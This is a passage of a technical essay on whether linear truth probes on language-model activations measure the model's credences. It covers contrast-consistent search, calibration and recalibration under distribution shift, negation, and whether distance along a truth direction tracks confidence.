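The raw output $\theta_{\text{mm}}\cdot x$ measures how far an activation lies towards the true side, but it isn't fitted to probabilities. In the one-number example, the averages are 1 and −1, so $\theta_{\text{mm}}$ is 2. An activation of 0.7 gives a raw output of 1.4 and a score of 0.80, although only 67% of statements with that activation are true. If every activation were ten times as large, $\theta_{\text{mm}}$ would be 20 and the same statement would have an activation of 7, a raw output of 140 and a score of practically 1. Training a logistic probe on the larger activations would produce smaller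 weights to compensate.

Marks and Tegmark have a corrected version, $\theta_{\text{mm}}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x$, which divides out the size and shape of the clouds. In the balanced Gaussian case it equals the true log-odds, and it gives the right score of 0.67 in the example. But it depends on the covariance of a particular dataset, so they use it only to test a probe on the kind of statements it was built from, and use the uncorrected version on other subjects. A researcher could instead use labelled statements to fit a scale and a constant to the raw output, which turns the output back into an estimate of how often such statements are true.

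This probe is useful because the best direction for predicting truth can differ from the direction in which truth changes the activation. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. Truth adds (1, 0) to it and falsehood adds (−1, 0), while a formal style adds $(f, f)$ whether or not the statement is true. The activation of a true statement is then $(1+f, f)$ and that of a false one is $(-1+f, f)$. Subtracting the second number from the first removes the effect of style, so a probe with weights (1, −1) classifies every statement correctly. The difference of means points along (1, 0) instead, if true and false statements are equally formal on average.

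Marks and Tegmark tested which kind of probe direction influences a model more. They trained probes on statements about cities and moved the activations of false Spanish translations towards "true" along each probe's direction. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels the false statements "true" as confidently as it does true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic direction 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, so the gap may not be general. The smaller model's results still show that a direction can predict truth very well without being the one that most affects the model's output.

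### Contrast-consistent search

The label-free method of Burns and colleagues is called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It takes a statement and its negation, with scores $p^+$ and $p^-$, and minimises

$$(p^{+}+p^{-}-1)^2+\min(p^{+},p^{-})^2$$

averaged over many such pairs. The consistency term on the left is zero when the two scores add up to 1. On its own it would allow a useless probe that gives 0.5 to everything, so Burns and colleagues added the confidence term on the right, which is zero only if one of the scores is 0.

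| Score of the statement | Score of its negation | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model's credence in a statement is 0.6, the correct scores for the statement and its negation are 0.6 and 0.4, which give a CCS loss of 0.16. Scores of 1 and 0 give a loss of zero. Even 0.6 and 0.2, which break the laws of probability, give only half the loss of the correct pair. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the loss doesn't reward a probe for finding the model's credences, because it isn't a strictly proper scoring rule. Applying a strictly proper rule requires knowing which statements are true, and CCS was designed to work without that information. They think that CCS could at best show which statements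 a model accepts, not how strongly.

The loss is zero whether the probe scores a true statement 1 and its negation 0 or the reverse, so it doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported whichever was more accurate.

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, describe the two terms of the CCS loss as measures of incoherence and indecisiveness. Credences should be coherent, but they don't have to be decisive. Before the toss of a fair coin, a person should give heads and tails 0.5 each, yet those credences have the highest loss of any coherent pair of scores.

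The confidence term rules out moderate scores, but dropping it doesn't solve the problem because it also contributes most to the probe's accuracy. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested probes on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Accuracy on statements about cities fell from 99% to 70% without the confidence term, but only to 98% without the consistency term. A linear probe reaches scores of 0 and 1 only as its log-odds become infinite, so the confidence term favours directions along which activations vary a lot. In pairs of statements that differ mainly in truth, the truth direction is often one of these.

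A probe can have a low CCS loss without having found truth. Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural networks with this loss on simple facts and their negations. At one layer of a Llama model, the loss was only 0.003, but accuracy was 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible. The average score was 0.990 for sentences without a negation and 0.012 for sentences with one, so the probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by subtracting each group's average activation. In the journal version, *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann add that after this step, linear probes couldn't separate the two groups but still found directions with a low loss and no relation to truth.

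### The observer argument

A logistic probe trained on labels doesn't have this defect, because log loss is a proper scoring rule. But a proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to report her own probabilities, and here the forecasts come from the probe. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that training penalises the probe for the numbers it returns but doesn't penalise the language model. Training therefore fits the probe to predict truth from whatever the activation contains, whether or not the model would make the same predictions.

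They compare the probe to an investor who gets all her information from an uncle who is reliably wrong about the stock market. When he says a share will rise, she predicts it will fall. Her forecasts are excellent, but they are the opposite of what he believes, and he buys shares based on his own forecasts.

The same thing can happen with a less perverse model. Suppose a model is 90% sure of each of a thousand statements, 700 of which are true, and the activation shows how sure the model is but contains nothing else that helps to tell the true statements from the false ones. If the probe scores them all at 0.9, the average log loss is 0.76. Scoring them all at 0.7 gives the lowest possible loss, 0.61, so training leads the probe to that score.

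A researcher who took this score for the model's credence would conclude that the model is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the statements are true. The probe's correction would hide the model's overconfidence from her. She would also mispredict the model's behavior. Suppose the model maximizes expected points, and a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses four, and not answering earns nothing. At a credence of 0.7, the expected value of answering is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so she would expect the model not to answer. At the model's actual credence of 0.9, the expected value is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so it will answer.

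A faithful probe would return 0.9, and its expected calibration error on these statements would be 0.2. A probe that accurately reports a miscalibrated model's credences must be miscalibrated in the same way, so if a probe's scores are well calibrated and the model's credences aren't, the scores can't be those credences. In that case, a researcher who chooses between probes by their calibration will choose the wrong one.

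Something like this may be happening in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model that answers questions about world events and gives a confidence for each answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasts the model stated with a confidence of 0.93 were right only 70% of the time. Scores from a correctness probe on the activations from its reasoning matched the actual frequencies more closely, with a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence.

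The paper's title suggests that the model's own confidence is the lower figure and that its answer overstates it. But the model's credence could equally be about 0.93, with the probe correcting it because it was trained on thousands of labelled successes and failures. Calibration figures can't decide between these explanations, since both predict a calibrated probe and an overconfident answer. Sarfati and colleagues do have other evidence that the probe detects something relevant to the forecast. When they removed or added evidence in the prompt, the probe predicted the direction of the change in the model's behaviour in 84% of cases. But the uncle's opinions would also predict which way his niece's forecasts move, so this result doesn't show that 0.7 is the model's own credence.

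*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives a further reason to suspect that a probe's score partly reflects the labels it was trained on. It compares probes with the model's own output margin, which is how far the model favours one answer over the other. Most of the probes' advantage came from a constant offset in that margin. The margin contained the information, but its cut-off was in the wrong place, and researchers could correct this without access to the activations. Training a probe on labels makes the same correction automatically when it sets the probe's constant. If the model acts on the uncorrected margin, the probe's better score is not what determines the model's answers.

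### Whether the order survives

One reply is that the correction changes the scale but not the order. If statements the model is 90% sure of are true 70% of the time, and statements it is 60% sure of are true 55% of the time, then a probe returns 0.7 and 0.55. Neither number is the model's credence, but the more confident belief still gets the higher score. This reply is more attractive if, as Schwarz suggests, credences measure comparative confidence, because then the order is most of what there is to find.

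There is some evidence that a probe's rankings carry over to new kinds of data better than the scale of its scores does. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a correctness probe on factual questions. The probe still ranked answers well on a set of mathematics problems, but its scores no longer worked as probabilities. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a truth probe on plain text and applied it to text in a chat format. The format shifted the scores by an offset without changing the truth direction, so the paper reported differences between scores instead of the scores themselves.

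However, these results concern how well a probe ranks statements by truth. The reply works only if the probe ranks them by the model's confidence, and the two rankings can differ if the model is overconfident about some subjects and not others. Suppose a model is 90% sure of each statement in a group about cities, of which 70% are true, and 80% sure of each in a group about chemical elements, of which 85% are true. An activation usually contains information about a statement's subject. A probe that can use this information will return 0.70 for the cities and 0.85 for the elements, which reverses the model's order. A more flexible probe with more training data will be better at using the subject in this way, so improving the probe can make it a worse guide to the model's confidence.

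Miao and Ungar's *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that the direction of a linear accuracy probe is nearly perpendicular to the direction behind a model's stated confidence, which suggests that this worry is more than theoretical. If both directions followed a single ordering of the model's beliefs, we would expect them to be closer. The finding isn't conclusive, because scores along perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together, depending on how the activations vary. The stated confidence may also fail to reflect the model's credences even if the probe does reflect them.

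Even if a probe ranked statements correctly by the model's confidence, the ranking wouldn't be enough to predict the model's decisions. If a mistake loses four points, whether the model should answer depends on whether its credence is above 0.8, and knowing that it is more confident of one statement than another doesn't tell us whether it is.

### Training on the model's answers

The observer argument depends on the labels, so another reply is to change them. A researcher could label each statement by whether the model calls it true, or by how often it does so. Log loss would then push the score towards the probability that the model calls the statement true, regardless of the facts about cities and elements.

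If the labels record only the model's single choice on each statement, a probe can predict the model's answers perfectly without capturing how confident the model is. Suppose the model always says "True" when it is 90% sure. All of the thousand statements then get the label "true", and the probe's score approaches 1 rather than 0.9.

Training a probe on the model's answer frequencies could preserve the model's credence. If the model says "True" in 90% of its attempts, the probe should return 0.9, even if only 70% of the statements are true. This works only if the frequency equals the credence, which Keeling and Street doubt. Both temperature and top-p sampling can distort the frequency. Top-p sampling, a common method, keeps only the smallest set of likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. If "True" has a probability of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, the software will pick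 "True" every time. Keeling and Street suggest setting the threshold to 1, so that no token is left out.

The meaning of a probe's score also depends on which frequency researchers count. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* trains some of its probes on the share of 50 attempts in which the model answers a question correctly. Suppose a model says 45 times that Tashkent is in Kazakhstan and five times that it is in Uzbekistan. Its share of correct answers is 10%, but it gives its most common answer 90% of the time. A low share of correct answers could therefore mean that the model is guessing or that it is sure and wrong, and a probe trained on that share wouldn't distinguish the two.

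The model's choices at different stakes would make better labels, because the probe would then estimate how the model will choose rather than whether the statement is true. In the game above, a model with a credence of 0.9 should answer as long as the penalty for a mistake is less than nine points. A researcher could find the penalty at which the model stops answering, convert it to a credence, and train the probe to predict that credence. The probe's score would still be an outsider's estimate, and this method has the same problems as the preference account.

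### When the two estimates coincide

The observer's estimate and the model's credence can be the same number, but only if the model is calibrated and the probe uses the same information as the model.

A probe can be calibrated and still return a score that differs from the model's credence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in each of a hundred statements, and 70 of them are true. Fifty of the statements are about capital cities, and 90% of those are true. The other fifty are about small towns, and 50% of those are true. The activation encodes which kind of place each statement is about, but the model doesn't use this information when it judges the statements. A probe that does use it will return 0.9 for the capitals and 0.5 for the towns. The model and the probe are then both perfectly calibrated, but they disagree about every statement. The model can also use information that the probe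 lacks, if it combines several layers or tokens and the probe has access to only one of them.

Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for a pattern of activations to represent a property such as truth. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The investor's forecasts meet the first condition but not the second, because her uncle doesn't use them. The third condition also matters, because a faithful probe would reproduce the model's mistakes about what is true, and training on truth labels removes those mistakes from the probe's scores.

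Training a probe on the truth can teach it to correct a model's mistakes only if the training data contain some. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) analyses a similar situation, in which the prompt always tells the model to give the true answer. Labels for "true" and labels for "prescribed answer" are then identical, so the training data can't determine which of the two the probe detects. In the same way, if a model judges every training statement correctly, training a probe on the truth produces the same probe as training it on the model's judgements. Marks and Tegmark's data come close to this, since they chose simple statements that their models were very likely to understand. When the model later misjudges a harder statement, a probe trained on such data might match the model's judgement instead of the facts.

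This fits the accuracy standard of Herrmann and Levinstein, who require accuracy only on questions where the model should have true beliefs. They compare this to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. The interpreter starts with sentences about whether it is raining, rather than about monetary policy, and looks for the speaker's mistakes after learning from the easy cases what her words mean.

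But easy statements can't fix a probability scale. The model is right about all of them and the probe can probably separate them perfectly, so whether a typical score is 0.8 or 0.99 depends on the strength of regularisation. To make intermediate scores meaningful, researchers have to include statements the model is unsure of. If they label those by truth, training matches the scores to how often such statements are true, and the scores again stop reflecting the model's overconfidence. Unless the model is already calibrated, truth labels can't both preserve its errors and fix a probability scale. To do both, researchers need labels that come from the model and record how strongly it favours an answer.

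## How well probe scores stay calibrated on new subjects and tasks

Training a probe on truth labels matches its scores to how often statements are true in the training data. Researchers already know which of those statements are true, so they want to use the probe on new ones. These may cover other subjects, take other forms or come from a collection with fewer true statements. Such a difference between the training data and the new data is called a distribution shift, and it can make a well-calibrated probe badly wrong even though the language model hasn't changed.

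### How calibration breaks and what can repair it

The simplest problem is a change in the base rate, the share of statements that are true. If it falls from 50% to 20%, the log-odds of every score should fall by 1.39, so a score of 0.8 should become 0.5, but the AUROC doesn't change.

A new subject or format can also shift the activations. In the earlier one-number example, activations centre on 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the correct log-odds equal the activation. Suppose that in a new format the centres move to 0.5 and −0.5 but the spread around each stays the same. The correct log-odds are then only half the activation. The probe still gives a statement with an activation of 1.39 a score of 0.80, but only 67% of such statements are true, so the probe is overconfident.

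In the worst case, the same activation indicates truth in one kind of statement and falsehood in another. Suppose a probe has learned to detect names that often occur together, such as "Paris" and "France". It correctly gives "Paris is in France" a high score, but it also gives a high score to the false statement "Paris is not in France".

Researchers can recalibrate a probe by collecting labelled statements of the new kind and fitting a function that turns old scores into new ones. Platt scaling starts from the old log-odds $z$ and fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$. Temperature scaling fits only one, $T$, which has nothing to do with the temperature at which a language model picks its words:

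$$s_{\text{Platt}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}},\qquad s_{\text{temp}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

Isotonic regression assumes no formula for converting old scores to new ones. It picks the function with the smallest squared error among all those that never give a higher old score a lower new one. If statements scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 are false, true, false and true, it returns 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The true statement at 0.4 ranks below the false one at 0.6, so both get the average of their labels, 1 and 0. The new scores of 0 and 1 each rest on a single statement, which shows how easily the method overfits a small sample.

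| What has changed | Right new log-odds | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate falls from 50% to 20% | $z-1.39$ | repairs it | can't repair it | repairs it |
| Clouds move halfway together | $z/2$ | repairs it | repairs it | repairs it |
| Scores are reversed for every statement | $-z$ | repairs it, with a negative $a$ | can't repair it | can't repair it |
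| Scores are reversed for half of the statements | 0 | can only flatten scores | can only flatten scores | can only flatten scores |

In the last row, the best any of these methods can do is score every statement 0.5, which is calibrated but doesn't help tell true statements from false ones.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tests a probe that estimates whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The probe's expected calibration error rose from between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data to 0.81 on an outside benchmark. It classified 14% of the benchmark's cases correctly with the old cut-off and 87% with a cut-off chosen for the benchmark. These two figures add up to about 100%, so the probe may have put nearly every case in one class with the old cut-off and in the other class with the new one.

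Recalibration helped that probe only where the base rate had changed, and it made accuracy slightly worse where the base rate was the same. Without labels, a user may not know whether the base rate has changed. Temperature scaling can't improve accuracy, because it never moves a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. Some methods try to estimate the new base rate without labels, but they start from the share of cases that the probe classifies as positive, which is wrong if the cut-off is wrong.

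### From simple statements to exam questions

Truth probes can transfer much better than this. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on simple statements about animals, cities, chemical symbols, science, inventors and Spanish words. They then tested the probes on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, and TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions.

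Bao and colleagues compared logistic regression, a small neural network, the difference-of-means probe and a linear support vector machine. The support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between true and false statements. Its raw output measures which side of the boundary an activation is on and how far away, so they used Platt scaling to turn it into a probability. They fitted the scaling by cross-validation on the simple statements, without any labels from the exam questions.

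All four probes generalized to the questions, and the support vector machine had the best accuracy and calibration. Bao and colleagues attribute this to both its decision boundary and the Platt scaling. Their probes trained on simple statements also generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. Adding worked examples to the prompt usually improved accuracy but often didn't improve calibration. On TriviaQA, the examples improved calibration only for the support vector machine. In related tests where the prompt supplied the relevant facts, some probes became more accurate but worse calibrated, which Bao and colleagues attribute to overconfidence.

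These tests were easy in one respect, because about half of the answers in each were right, close to the share of true examples in the training data. Bao and colleagues paired each MMLU question with one right and one wrong answer, and 55% of the model's TriviaQA answers were right. Neither test shows what would happen to the scores if only a tenth of the answers were right.

Bao and colleagues also used the support vector machine to choose which TriviaQA answers to trust. They sampled 20 answers to each question, of which 55.3% were right overall, and kept the 80.3% that scored above 0.5. Of the kept answers, 64.1% were right. It follows that only about 20% of the discarded answers were right, but also that the probe kept nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers. The procedure uses only the cut-off at 0.5, so it can't show whether answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

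A probe's accuracy on new tasks seems to depend a lot on its training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a linear probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The probe was 82% accurate on other questions from the same set, but averaged only 54% across eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Training on more than 40 datasets instead raised accuracy on new kinds of task to about 70%. The variety of the datasets mattered more than the number of examples, and about ten examples from each were enough for good results.

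### Negation

The best-known failure of transfer involves negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann found it in 2023 when they rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters. Probes trained on other subjects were over 80% accurate on scientific facts but only 37% to 41% accurate on the negated versions. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

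An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing, so the probes must often have classified negated statements backwards. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not more generally.

Later work suggests that the failure isn't inevitable. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, separated a general truth direction from one that works only for affirmative statements, and their classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negations of the same statements in eight Llama models. The probes failed on all six topics in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models but succeeded on all six in the strongest model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which shows that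 the scores aren't reversed but is far too weak a test to show that they are calibrated.

### Unfamiliar wording

A probe can fail on new statements because it learned the wrong feature, or because the model doesn't separate true from false on those statements. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tried to isolate the second cause. They reworded statements and trained new probes on the reworded versions, so no probe had to transfer from one wording to another.

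Haller and colleagues altered statements by adding typing errors and stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, and putting the words in the order used by Yoda in *Star Wars*. They measured how unfamiliar each altered statement was by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the statement's tokens. If a model gives every token in a sentence a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. To check this measure, they used the OLMo models, whose training data are public, and confirmed that statements with high perplexity contain word sequences that are rare in those data.

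On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as the wording became less familiar, measured by average perplexity. Haller and colleagues summarised this with a standardised slope, which is zero if unfamiliar wording makes no difference and more negative the faster the AUROC falls. The slope was −0.43 for a linear probe on these statements and reached −1.76 for a small neural network on MMLU questions. Among the models they compared, it ranged from −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, so larger models weren't necessarily more robust.

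Unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the drops in AUROC, because translation lowered the AUROC more than the other changes did but hardly raised the perplexity. Negation affected neither the perplexity nor the small neural network's AUROC. The negation result is good evidence that the 2023 failure came from the trained probes, because the activations still separated true negated statements from false ones when a probe had suitable training data.

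If true and false statements are harder to separate in unfamiliar wording, calibrated scores have to be closer to the base rate. A probe that keeps the scale it learned on clean sentences will then be overconfident unless the activations move towards the middle by the right amount. The model may also be less sure whether these statements are true. Haller and colleagues asked the model whether each statement was true and recorded the probability it gave to the answer "true". The AUROC of that probability fell even faster than the probes' as perplexity rose (slope −0.64), so the decline isn't only a fault in the probes. But someone who is sure that Paris is in France doesn't become less sure when she reads the claim with a typing error. If the probe does measure a credence, that credence depends on the wording as well as on the proposition.

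### One answer or the chance of success

For correctness probes, calibration can mean two things. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes response calibration, which concerns a single answer, from capability calibration, which concerns the model's chance of answering a question correctly. Suppose a model names Uzbekistan in 70% of its attempts to say where Tashkent is, and Kazakhstan in the rest. When it answers "Kazakhstan", the ideal score is 0 for that response but still 0.7 for the model's capability on the question.

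If $\mu$ is the chance that an attempt is right, $s$ the score and $C$ the outcome of one attempt (1 for right, 0 for wrong), then averaging over attempts gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-C)^2\big]=(s-\mu)^2+\mu(1-\mu)$$

The left-hand side is the expected Brier score for single responses, and the first term on the right is the Brier score for capability. At $s=\mu=0.7$, the capability score is a perfect 0, but the expected response score is 0.21. The difference comes from the randomness of the model's answers, which no score given before the answer can remove.

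The distinction matters for predicting repeated attempts. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt has a 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% chance of at least one success in four. Someone who knows only whether one particular attempt succeeded has to predict 0% or 100%. Yang and colleagues predicted whether Qwen3-8B would solve each problem in a set of competition mathematics problems at least once in 64 attempts. The mean squared error was 0.154 when they used the known outcome of one attempt, and 0.013 when they used a linear probe trained to estimate capability.

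Yang and colleagues estimated $\mu$ by sampling 100 answers to each question. Their linear probe used the activation at the last token of the question, averaged over layers, so its score was fixed before the model had written anything. The probe was often very well calibrated on questions from the dataset it was trained on. For Olmo 3 7B, its calibration error was 0.03 on TriviaQA and 0.01 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. A capability score is even further from a credence in a particular answer than a response score is, because it would be the same 0.7 whether the model answered "Uzbekistan" or "Kazakhstan".

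The table gives capability Brier scores for probes on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions that the model nearly always gets wrong.

| Training data | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on SimpleQA | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.103 | 0.089 | 0.027 |
| SimpleQA | 0.569 | 0.026 | 0.853 |
| GSM8K | 0.257 | 0.863 | 0.029 |
| **Model's average accuracy** | 65% | 4% | 96% |

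Always predicting 96%, the model's success rate on GSM8K, would give a Brier score of at least 0.84 on SimpleQA. The probe trained on GSM8K does no better. It had very few failures to learn from, and its scores apparently stayed high on SimpleQA, where the model got almost every question wrong. The probe trained on TriviaQA had plenty of successes and failures to learn from, and it transferred well to both other datasets. But TriviaQA probes don't transfer well for every model. For Qwen3-8B, the TriviaQA probe had a Brier score of 0.241 on GSM8K, compared with 0.038 for a probe trained on GSM8K.

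Yang and colleagues also provide a real example of calibration without discrimination. They asked Qwen3-8B whether it could answer each SimpleQA question and took the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. The model was right only 3% of the time, and its confidence was much higher than that, so the calibration error was 0.66. Isotonic regression reduced the error to 0.02 but left the rank correlation between confidence and success at −0.06. The recalibrated scores reflected how rarely the model succeeds on such questions but gave almost no indication of which ones it would get right.

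### Correctness probes on new tasks

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to predict the quality of a model's answers and tested them on data increasingly different from the training data. They measured how much average quality rises as one discards the answers the probe scored worst. On their scale, 1 is the best possible result and 0 is the result of discarding answers at random.

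For short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 on its own kind of data. It scored 0.46 when trained on a varied mix that excluded the test dataset, and 0.35 when trained only on other kinds of task. A probe on the last layer fell from 0.54 to −0.14, so the choice of layer mattered much more on new data than on familiar data. The model's probability for its own answer needed no training and scored 0.57, better than either probe on new tasks. For long answers, most probes did little better than chance outside their training data.

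Stacey and colleagues then trained linear probes separately on each dataset and found that they still worked well. The activations therefore contain information about correctness on new tasks, but the relation between activations and correctness has changed. Recalibrating an old probe can't fix this, because Platt scaling and the other methods use only the probe's score. Researchers have to train a new probe on the activations.

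The same pattern appears when models judge computer programs. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked models whether their own programs were correct, and trained probes to predict whether the model's verdict was right. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when the programming language changed. When the researchers moved a probe from competition problems to practical tasks that use software libraries, its AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.48, no better than chance.

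Some of the probe's remaining success came from differences in difficulty between problems. When Campos and colleagues compared only verdicts on the same problem, the AUROC for Qwen3-Coder after a change of language was about 0.62. The probe's score therefore largely reflects how often the model misjudges programs for a given problem, and only weakly indicates whether it has misjudged a particular program.

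Campos and colleagues also searched for six directions in the activation that control the verdict, meaning that copying an activation's values along them from one run of the model to another also carries over the verdict. In Qwen3-Coder, a probe restricted to these directions fell only from 0.76 to 0.73 when the language changed, whereas probes on six random directions scored 0.48 to 0.61. In gpt-oss-20b, the directions had no reliable advantage over random ones. In some of that model's layers, the copied values nearly always determined the verdict but predicted its correctness no better than random directions did.

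Confidence measures that don't use activations have similar problems. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests a method based on agreement between a model's answers. When the language of the questions changed, the method's average calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. But when the type of mathematics problem changed, one version that was well calibrated on its own kind of data did worse than raw token probabilities.

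### Whose error it is

If a probe stays well calibrated on a new subject without recalibration, this suggests that the activations contain information about truth in a similar form in both subjects. A probe that had learned only peculiarities of its training data would be unlikely to stay calibrated. People can then use the score as a probability when they decide which answers to check, but good calibration doesn't make the score the model's credence.

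Poor calibration is just as ambiguous. A probe might give a score of 0.9 to each of a group of history statements, of which only 75% are true. Either the probe's scale doesn't carry over to history, or the model is 90% sure of these statements and therefore overconfident. Recalibrating the probe on labelled history statements would change the score to 0.75 in both cases, and in the second it would hide the model's overconfidence. How the model's choices change with the stakes could help to tell the two cases apart.

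## Whether distance along a truth direction measures confidence

A linear probe's log-odds are proportional to an activation's distance from the boundary between true and false. Recalibration changes how that distance converts into a score, but not what the distance measures. If the score measures the model's degree of belief, activations should lie farther from the boundary when the model is more confident.

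### What a graded direction is

A truth direction is graded if, among statements on the same side of the boundary, those for which the model has stronger evidence lie further from it. Evidence is whatever the model uses to judge a statement, such as facts memorised in training. A model may have seen the claim that Paris is in France thousands of times and the claim that Nukus is in Uzbekistan only twice. On a graded direction, both statements could lie on the true side, but the one about Paris would be further from the boundary.

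A probe can be accurate, and even calibrated, when distance along its direction doesn't measure the model's confidence. In the earlier one-number example, where the log-odds equal the activation, true statements with activations of 0.5 and 3 score 0.62 and 0.95. An observer should trust the second statement more, because few false statements have an activation of 3. But the activations of true statements might differ because of topic or style, and the model might be equally sure of both statements.

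Familiarity could produce such a spread. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of Polish-language models, activation probes separated famous athletes from obscure real ones with an AUROC of at least 0.998. If a truth probe picks up some of this signal, claims about famous people will score higher even when the model has no evidence for the particular claim.

Wording could have a similar effect. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on only the words of Marks and Tegmark's statements. A classifier trained on number comparisons was 49% accurate on Spanish translations, no better than guessing, so wording doesn't explain why the original probes did so well on the translations. But wording could still affect the distances, because a phrase could move true and false statements equally far towards "true", raising all their scores without showing which are true.

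The score also depends on the length of the activation vector. In a probe without a constant, doubling the length doubles the log-odds, which turns a score of 0.8 into 0.94. *Correctness Is a Direction* avoids this by scaling every activation to length 1. It also shows that a very consistent direction can measure something other than correctness. The difference between activations with a right answer and with no answer was more consistent across questions than the difference between right and wrong answers. But the first difference mostly reflected whether an answer was present at all, and in three small models, using it to choose answers was less accurate than using the models' own token probabilities.

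*Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) comes closer to testing whether distance along a direction measures degree, but it studies plausibility rather than truth. It computes directions between categories of events, such as improbable and impossible ones, and finds that they reflect how people categorise events. Plausibility differs from confidence in truth, since a model may be sure that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia even though it could easily have been.

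### How a truth direction could arise

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that truth directions arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false statements. In a collection of news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore better predict the text that follows.

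They studied this in a one-layer transformer trained on sequences of four tokens, which we can think of as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". In some sequences both capitals are right, and in the others both are random. After training, the model's attention step adds several vectors to the residual stream:

- For "France", it adds a vector for the memorised capital, Paris, and subtracts one for France.
- For the city that follows, it adds a vector for the country that goes with that city and subtracts one for the city.

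If the city is Paris, the additions and subtractions cancel. If it is Rome, they don't, so the activation is longer.

Suppose each vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. The activation at the city token contains one vector for the city, one for its position in the sequence, and half the sum of the four vectors above. The activation's length is √2 = 1.41 after "France Paris" and √3 = 1.73 after "France Rome". Layer normalisation then divides the activation by its length, which reduces the position component from 1 to 1/1.41 = 0.71 after the true pair and to 1/1.73 = 0.58 after the false one. A linear probe can separate the pairs using this component alone.

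Normalisation also makes the next prediction sharper after a true pair, because dividing by a smaller length leaves a bigger gap between the model's output for "Tokyo" and its outputs for other cities. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that "Tokyo" ties with "Paris" after the false pair "France Rome", so there is no gap.

Their theorem about truth directions shows that a model with this structure separates true from false pairs linearly only after normalisation. This separation doesn't imply graded confidence, because the projection in the proof is 1 divided by the activation's length, which has one value for all true pairs and another for all false pairs. The sharper predictions don't provide a graded confidence in the first pair either, since they concern the second capital.

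The same mechanism could produce graded values if the model had memorised some facts better than others. Suppose the model adds the memorised capital and country with a strength between 0 and 1, and nothing else changes. The position component would then be as follows.

| Strength of memory | After a true pair | After a false pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

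Better-remembered facts would lie further from the middle, as they must if distance along the direction measures confidence. The theorem doesn't cover facts remembered to different degrees, because it assumes that the model has memorised every fact equally well.
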